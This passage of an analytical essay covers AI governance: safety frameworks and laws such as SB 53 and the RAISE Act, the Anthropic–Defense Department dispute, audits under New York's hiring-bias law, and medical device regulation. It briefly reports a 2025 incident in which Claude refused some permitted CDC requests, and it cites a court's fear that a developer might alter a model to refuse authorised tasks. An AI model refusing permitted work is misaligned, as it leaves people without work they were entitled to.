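The objection is convincing about who should decide, but not about whether developers have set their thresholds in the wrong place. A company could choose a stricter limit than most voters would. Developers also know their models best, so an outside body would need extensive access to set better limits. Singhal suggests giving companies a reason to grant such access. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to prove that its model had not caused a reported harm, while one that registered them with a public authority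 would have its compliance judged against a recognised standard.

### When policies become legal duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned the largest developers' frameworks into a legal requirement. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, these companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law requires them to publish transparency reports, sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections.

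The word "implement" makes a company's own promises enforceable. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's attorney general enforces the penalties. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework. But the law does not tell developers where to set their thresholds, so the attorney general can punish a company for breaking a promise but not for promising too little. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the promises vaguer, since it would be hard to prove that a developer had violated a commitment to "consider" a pause.

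Under SB 53, a company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Such a rule would have made the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions much easier to judge.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis from the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Developers must instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office. For a company with billions in revenue, a $1 million penalty looks more like the small fine at the Haifa day-care centres than the strong sanctions in the pollution experiment, although bad publicity might cost the company far more. Singhal points out that the law also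 creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer had written in its own safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to loosen it and bring it much closer to SB 53. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

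The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted, goes further in regulating what safety policies contain. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for models that pose systemic risks. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. They must examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed only if a model stays within it.

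European developers and their foreign competitors still choose that level themselves, so the code only partly answers Singhal's objection. But the AI Office can question their choice, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

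### Google's pledge and Anthropic's pause

Companies can also accept limits that no law requires. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

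In February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

Google's old principles banned work on weapons, so an employee asked to build one could cite them and refuse. The new principles are still written in the language of ethics, but they replace the ban with a review of each project, which a lawful weapon might pass. The new framing probably did not cause this change of policy. OpenAI and Meta had already relaxed their own limits on military work, and Google may have rewritten its principles to compete for the same contracts.

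Anthropic's safety framework had committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, a new version dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

That is a serious argument, since a pause by one company could drive its customers to rivals without making anyone safer. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and competition makes such a promise useful to outsiders. The previous version also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Stelling and colleagues praise the company for explaining the change at length, which other developers had not done.

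Both cases support Mittelstadt's view that companies abandon their principles when following them becomes expensive and nobody can enforce them. However, Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, and nobody outside the company knows how many weapons contracts it turned down in that time.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it refused to give up two limits on the US Department of Defense's use of its Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign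 intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block a prohibited use, so the limits depended on the department policing itself.

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government and defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force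 it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would treat the company as a supply chain risk. Federal judges wrote in an April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the formal decision.

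#### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise.

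Anthropic also argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect them. Amodei added a moral objection in his public statement, writing that AI can in some cases undermine democratic values and that the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

These arguments could lead to different results as the technology improves. If Claude became reliable enough, Anthropic would have to drop its technical objection to autonomous weapons or find another reason to refuse, but its objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger. Amodei may have put a moral concern in technical terms so that people would listen, like the ethics workers whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, or he may have thought that the technical problem was real.

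#### The government's argument

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it.

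The democratic part of this argument is strong. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither has any say in who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that software will not refuse a task during an operation. The government pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

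Anthropic agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. It wanted only to refuse to supply its product for two purposes, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government's position also assumes that elected representatives have considered and approved any lawful use, but they may not have considered the uses of a new technology.

At the end of February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, accepting the clause that Anthropic had refused. The terms OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes but prohibit using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement protected limits similar to Anthropic's and that it would also keep its own technical safeguards. However, the department writes its own policy, so it can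 change part of what the contract prohibits.

The dispute clearly shows two framings of the same product. The department thought it was enough for a use to be legal, while Anthropic also asked whether Claude was reliable enough and whether the use was right. The department could cancel Anthropic's contracts and buy from someone else, so the framings do not explain who prevailed in the contract talks.

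#### In court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The court also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a danger.

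The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had already refused in April to suspend the designation. It considered financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

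On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear concerns how Anthropic builds its models, so it applies even if the company has no access to the copies that the military already uses.

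On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

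Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the strongest version of Mittelstadt's claim. The company kept two limits even though it said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But its reputation for safety is commercially valuable, so the refusal may also have helped its business. Even a complete victory in court would not restore the limits, because the California ruling leaves the department free to choose a supplier that does not ask for them.

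## Audits of a bias law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Unlike a company's pledge, it applies to employers whether or not they care about bias. Researchers and state auditors have since checked how employers responded.

### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs or promotions. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer or agency must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Enforcement began on 5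 July 2023.

The audit compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software's vendor or have a financial stake in either, but the city doesn't approve auditors. Employers must make sure an audit takes place, although most of them lease the software from a vendor that controls much of the information an auditor would want.

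A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

Local Law 144 does not require any particular audit result. An employer can publish an audit that shows a large racial gap and keep using the tool, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms. The department enforces this law but not the laws against discrimination. It refers applicants who think the software discriminated against them to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

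Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. Under the department's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The supermarket chain could avoid the law by telling recruiters to give the ranking and the applicant's experience equal weight. A rival using the same software would need an audit if it told recruiters to give the ranking the most weight.

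According to earlier research summarised in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), industry lobbying helped shape both this definition and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age. Some of the law's weaknesses may therefore reflect the industry's power more than the council's framing.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the software advances 300 men and 250 women, the selection rates are 30 and 25 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83.

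Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline US federal agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The software passes with a ratio of 0.83. However, this is only a rule of thumb, and a court may find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, but it requires employers to publish the figures needed to apply it.

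A tool can have a passing ratio even when luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the software gave men and women the same chance of being selected, a gap of five percentage points or more among these 2,000 applicants would appear about once in 80 times. Luck matters much more in small groups. In one of the sample audits in the city's rules, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

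Totals can also hide a gap. The same 2,000 applicants might have applied for jobs in two salary bands:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-paid jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 0.65 |
| Lower-paid jobs | 100 of 500 (20%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 1.20 |
| All jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 0.83 |

Women fall far below the four-fifths line for the higher-paid jobs but do better than men for the lower-paid ones, which lifts the overall ratio above the line. Local Law 144 does not require a breakdown by salary, so an employer could publish only the overall ratio of 0.83 and comply.

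If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading when employers interview only the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1.00, even if the top 20 scorers are 16 men and four women. If the employer interviews only those 20, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

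The supermarket chain's audit compares women with men, so it might detect some of the harm to mothers, but it would miss the harm to former prisoners and people who had been ill.

### Why silence proves little

The best-known early check of compliance is *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

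The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software or may have decided that the law did not cover it. Others may have sent their notices by email, been waiting for an auditor, or never heard of the law. Some may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can't distinguish between these cases, because the employer decides whether the law applies and does not have to explain its decision. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, calls all 391 "covered employers", but nobody outside those companies could know whether the law covered them all.

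The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied an audit. The remaining employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. This is only one company's account, but it shows that even a disclosure law can lead an employer to stop using a tool.

There are signs that some employers hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews with 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), people in the audit industry said that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market failed the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down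 a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

A cautious lawyer might recommend hiding the audit, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines under Local Law 144 could in theory reach $547,500 a year. They argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, although the settlement they cite was smaller than that, at $365,000. But an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to fear even the maximum fine.

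These results fit Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance only in part, because most of the employers in the sample did not show even the outward signs of compliance. One reason may be that companies are more willing to produce paperwork when it protects them. An anti-discrimination policy helps a company in court, while a bias audit can be used against it.

The disclosures that did exist gave applicants little help. Students often failed to find a notice or an audit, even after clicking through an average of 17 or more pages. None of the audit reports explained the results well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. An applicant who objects to the software may ask for another selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

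### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

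This result is not necessarily worse than the nine low ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because it counts audits and theirs counts individual ratios. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53 per cent. The nine low ratios in the earlier study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 distinct reports.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the rules exclude those applicants from the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate is between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

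In the earlier example, the software advanced 250 of 1,000 women. Suppose there were 200 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 200 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 250 ÷ 1,200, or 21 per cent. If all were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 450 ÷ 1,200, or 37.5 per cent. With the men's rate still at 30 per cent, the published ratio is 0.83, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.25.

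By this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits that disclosed their missing data could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The rules allow an auditor to use test data when an employer has too few records of real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on such data. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to be equal across groups even if the software is biased. Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some of the same results, so readers couldn't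 tell how any one company had treated its own applicants.

Some of the calculations were unsound. The rules compare each group with the most selected group, so an impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.

Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which mostly removes Indigenous applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) calls for abolishing this exception because it omits some of the people most vulnerable to bias. However, auditors want the exception because results for very small groups are unreliable, as the example of the 17 Native American women shows. Studies of medical devices face the same difficulty with small groups of patients. Pooling several years of data would be better than publishing an unreliable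 number or none.

These audits do not show whether the law's focus on disclosure caused their poor quality, because lawmakers could have kept that focus and still required real data and a standard format. No one has shown whether the law reduced discrimination in hiring either, which would require comparison with data from before the law or from similar employers elsewhere.

### How the city enforced the law

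The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

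The choice of companies made this review even weaker. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from Cornell and ACLU lists of companies with published audits. The city had therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing, which might include the worst offenders.

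The city otherwise relied mainly on complaints, and received very few. One reason may be that complaints were misdirected. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know employers are using.

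The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified. Without such work, the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that few employers break the law.

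Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's audit found that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in the ACLU study and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

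Poor enforcement is a serious alternative to framing as an explanation for what happened in New York. With proper inspections and larger fines, a law with the same text might have produced many more audits. But employers could still have used a tool with a low ratio, because the text allows it.

Since the start of 2026 the department has had a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New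 York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring and promotion tools affect employees.

### Inside Barcelona's employment agency

An audit can go much further than Local Law 144 requires. In August 2026 Galdón-Clavell published an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which finds candidates for employers using a commercial platform called TalentClue. An analyst turns a vacancy into search terms, TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

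Overall, women and men did about equally well. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But there were gaps in shortlisting:

| Records compared | Men shortlisted (%) | Women shortlisted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 9.45 | 7.43 | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 8.12 | 6.74 | 0.83 |
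| Full-time jobs | 11.87 | 9.00 | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 11.74 | 12.12 | 1.03 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 0.78 |

Women and men showed no meaningful difference in jobs paying less than €15,000. Women were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and they were behind men in 15 of 20 sectors. The gaps were largest in full-time and better-paid work, a pattern that resembles the invented example of the two salary bands.

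Some of the more dramatic findings are less reliable. The ratio of 0.30 for non-binary candidates is based on 285 records, of which about ten led to a shortlist. The result for candidates from outside the EU is based on only 242 records. Galdón-Clavell flags both results as tentative. People over 55 were missing altogether, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell mentions that the agency may have failed to reach them, or that somebody may have removed them from the data.

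The salary figures also need some caution, because men's shortlisting rate was below 10 per cent in every salary band but 11.9 per cent overall, which is only possible if many records fall outside the three bands. The audit can't determine whether the gaps came from the candidates, from TalentClue or from the analysts. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24 per cent of the records did not give a gender. TalentClue did not reveal how it ranks people, and the analysts kept no record of their search terms, although the platform let them filter by sex and age.

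Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system fair, but that depends on which stage the auditor examined. The audit reports that about 18 per cent of candidates were shortlisted in 2017, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. This implies rates of roughly 21 and 15 per cent. A simple annual audit of shortlisting would have flagged the resulting ratio of about 0.7. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points and the system would have passed, although nobody had documented any attempt to reduce the gap.

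The audit's author founded and runs Eticas, which sells bias audits and software for complying with Local Law 144. The paper recommends continuous monitoring, a related service, which is a reason to check that recommendation carefully. But the gaps in full-time and mid-salary shortlisting come from large samples and do not depend on the recommendation.

To avoid the framing trap, an employer would have to follow applicants from the advertisement to the job offer. Barcelona Activa had kept five years of records, so the audit could trace candidates through much of this process, but nobody could tell which step had caused the gaps.

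### Laws that can stop a system

Local Law 144 is a weak example of what legal compliance can achieve, because its drafters chose not to require a particular result. By contrast, in 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined personal data from different public agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Galdón-Clavell notes that the court found SyRI unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

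The government had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk. The court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI was too opaque for anyone to verify that the intrusion into people's privacy was justified. The groups that sued did not have to prove that the system had wrongly accused anybody. Secrecy helped to defeat the government because it had to justify what it was doing, whereas secrecy protects an employer in New York because outsiders can't show that the law applies.

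The ruling suggests that treating a risk as a legal matter can lead to more than paperwork. But the judges were applying a human right, so the legal question included an ethical one, and outsiders had to sue to raise it. Private employers do not usually have to justify their software in court before someone has shown that it harmed them.

Illinois has gone further than New York in regulating results. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The law also bars them from using postcodes as a stand-in for such a group. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies mainly on notices and does not require audits, but it lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination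 claim. This could encourage employers to test, but it could also lead judges to accept a poor test as proof of fairness, as they often did with the complaint procedures that Krieger and colleagues studied.

Comparing hiring in these states would be a good test of Edelman's theory about procedural duties, but researchers would have to separate the effect of each law from differences in the states' enforcement and employers.

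### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act requires more for hiring software than New York's law does. The maker of a high-risk system has to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for likely biases, and design it so that people can oversee it. After selling the system, the maker has to keep collecting data on how it performs. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

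These duties depend mainly on what the software is for, not on how much weight recruiters give it, which closes much of the gap New York left open. Wright and colleagues recommended the same change for Local Law 144.

The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio, and according to Galdón-Clavell neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Makers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so one could accept a gap between men and women that another would treat as a defect. Much will therefore depend on how many systems the authorities inspect.

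The Barcelona audit points to a problem with monitoring after sale. The Act requires the maker to do this monitoring, but the employer or agency holds most of the data on who applied, who was shortlisted and who was hired. Barcelona Activa, meanwhile, could not see how TalentClue ranked candidates. Unless contracts require makers and users to share this information, neither will be able to trace an unfair result to its cause.

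The high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Equality and data protection laws still apply, so an applicant in Barcelona can already sue an employer for discrimination, but she can't yet count on the software's maker to have kept records that would help her prove it.

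## Medical device approvals, trials and recalls

Makers of hiring tools can mostly decide for themselves when a tool is good enough to sell, but makers of medical software usually have to convince a regulator that their product is safe and works. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also requires makers to report certain problems after the sale. Device law comes closer than the other laws discussed so far to treating risk purely as a matter of technical reliability. But it also lets officials keep a product off the market, so its results may be due to that power rather than to the reliability framing.

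### From intended use to clearance

A device's intended use is its maker's statement of what the device is for and which patients it is for. Suppose a company builds software to detect bleeding on brain scans. If the company says the software moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, a missed bleed causes some delay, because the radiologist will still read every scan. If the company says the software can rule out bleeding on its own, a missed bleed could kill someone, so this claim needs far stronger evidence, even if the code is identical.

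The FDA puts devices in three classes according to risk, with bandages in Class I and pacemakers in Class III. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 690 of 692 AI devices were in Class II. The class, together with whether anything similar is already on sale, determines how a device reaches the market. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Two were exempt, and the rest took one of three routes:

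| Route | When makers use it | What they must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | 877 |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | It is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 2 |

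A company that wants 510(k) clearance compares its product with an older device it has chosen, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, provided the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the new device is at least as safe and effective. The company with the brain scan software might run it on several hundred stored scans for which doctors already know the answer, and show that it finds as many bleeds as the predicate. It might not have to test the software on any new patients.

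This shortcut makes sense for small improvements to familiar products, which are common. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. About 96 per cent went through the 510(k) route.

The weakness of clearing a device by comparing it with an older one, the predicate, is that the predicate may have been cleared the same way. If reviewers treated a loss of one percentage point in accuracy as equivalent each time, five generations of devices could lose five points without anyone having approved a five-point drop. Vaughan's account of the space shuttle describes the same kind of drift. Windecker and colleagues add that FDA rules don't stop a company from choosing a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

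### Managing risks and changes

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker lists everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and judges whether the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risks. It should try to make the design safer before relying on alarms or printed warnings. After the device is sold, the maker has to collect information on actual problems and revise its estimates.

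For example, the brain scan software might miss five of every 100 bleeds. If radiologists find four of those five in time, one in every 100 patients with a bleed suffers a harmful delay. The company could make the software more sensitive, but it would then flag more healthy brains, and radiologists who see too many false alarms may start to ignore its alerts. ISO 14971 requires the company to assess that new risk too.

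The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Under this definition, a patient whose scan is read correctly by software has not been harmed, even if she would have refused to let software read it.

Faheem, Haq and colleagues (2025) complain in *Integrating Ethical Principles Into the Regulation of AI-Driven Medical Software* that risk assessment considers only a device's intended use. That is too harsh on the standard, whose 2019 edition asks makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, though the maker still decides what is foreseeable. Their complaint that regulators have no mechanism for directly comparing the safety of two similar algorithms is stronger, because a hospital choosing between two cleared products may be unable to tell which one misses fewer bleeds.

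Makers of AI devices also want to keep retraining their software, but a significant change to a device usually requires a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company agree some changes in advance. Its plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The company in the example could plan to retrain its software on images from new brands of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still found 95 per cent of bleeds on a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could release such versions without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new application. Teaching the software to detect tumours as well would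 almost certainly require one.

These plans resemble the if-then rules in AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, but a device maker that wanted to relax the 95 per cent limit would have to go back to the FDA. xAI needed no outside approval to remove its limits on performance in cyber tests after Grok 4 exceeded them.

The FDA has not finished its guidance on AI devices. It published a draft on managing them throughout their life in January 2025, and finishing it is a top priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Its work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess, test and monitor devices that use generative AI. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the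 paper's main idea as judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Both measures are about mistakes, so a device that made very few would raise little concern on either.

### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, AI medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, or its counterpart for laboratory tests. A notified body examines most devices that carry more than minimal risk. One procedure covers both laws, but device law is mainly about safety and performance, while the AI Act also requires makers to consider risks to fundamental rights and check their training data for bias. These requirements add part of an ethical framing to a system built on reliability.

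*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 academic articles published between 2018 and 2025. The most common complaints were about the legal framework itself, including overlapping rules on risk management and monitoring after sale. European regulators also rely heavily on harmonised standards, technical documents that a manufacturer can follow to show that it meets the law. No such standards exist yet for AI medical devices, so some companies use FDA guidance to work through the European process.

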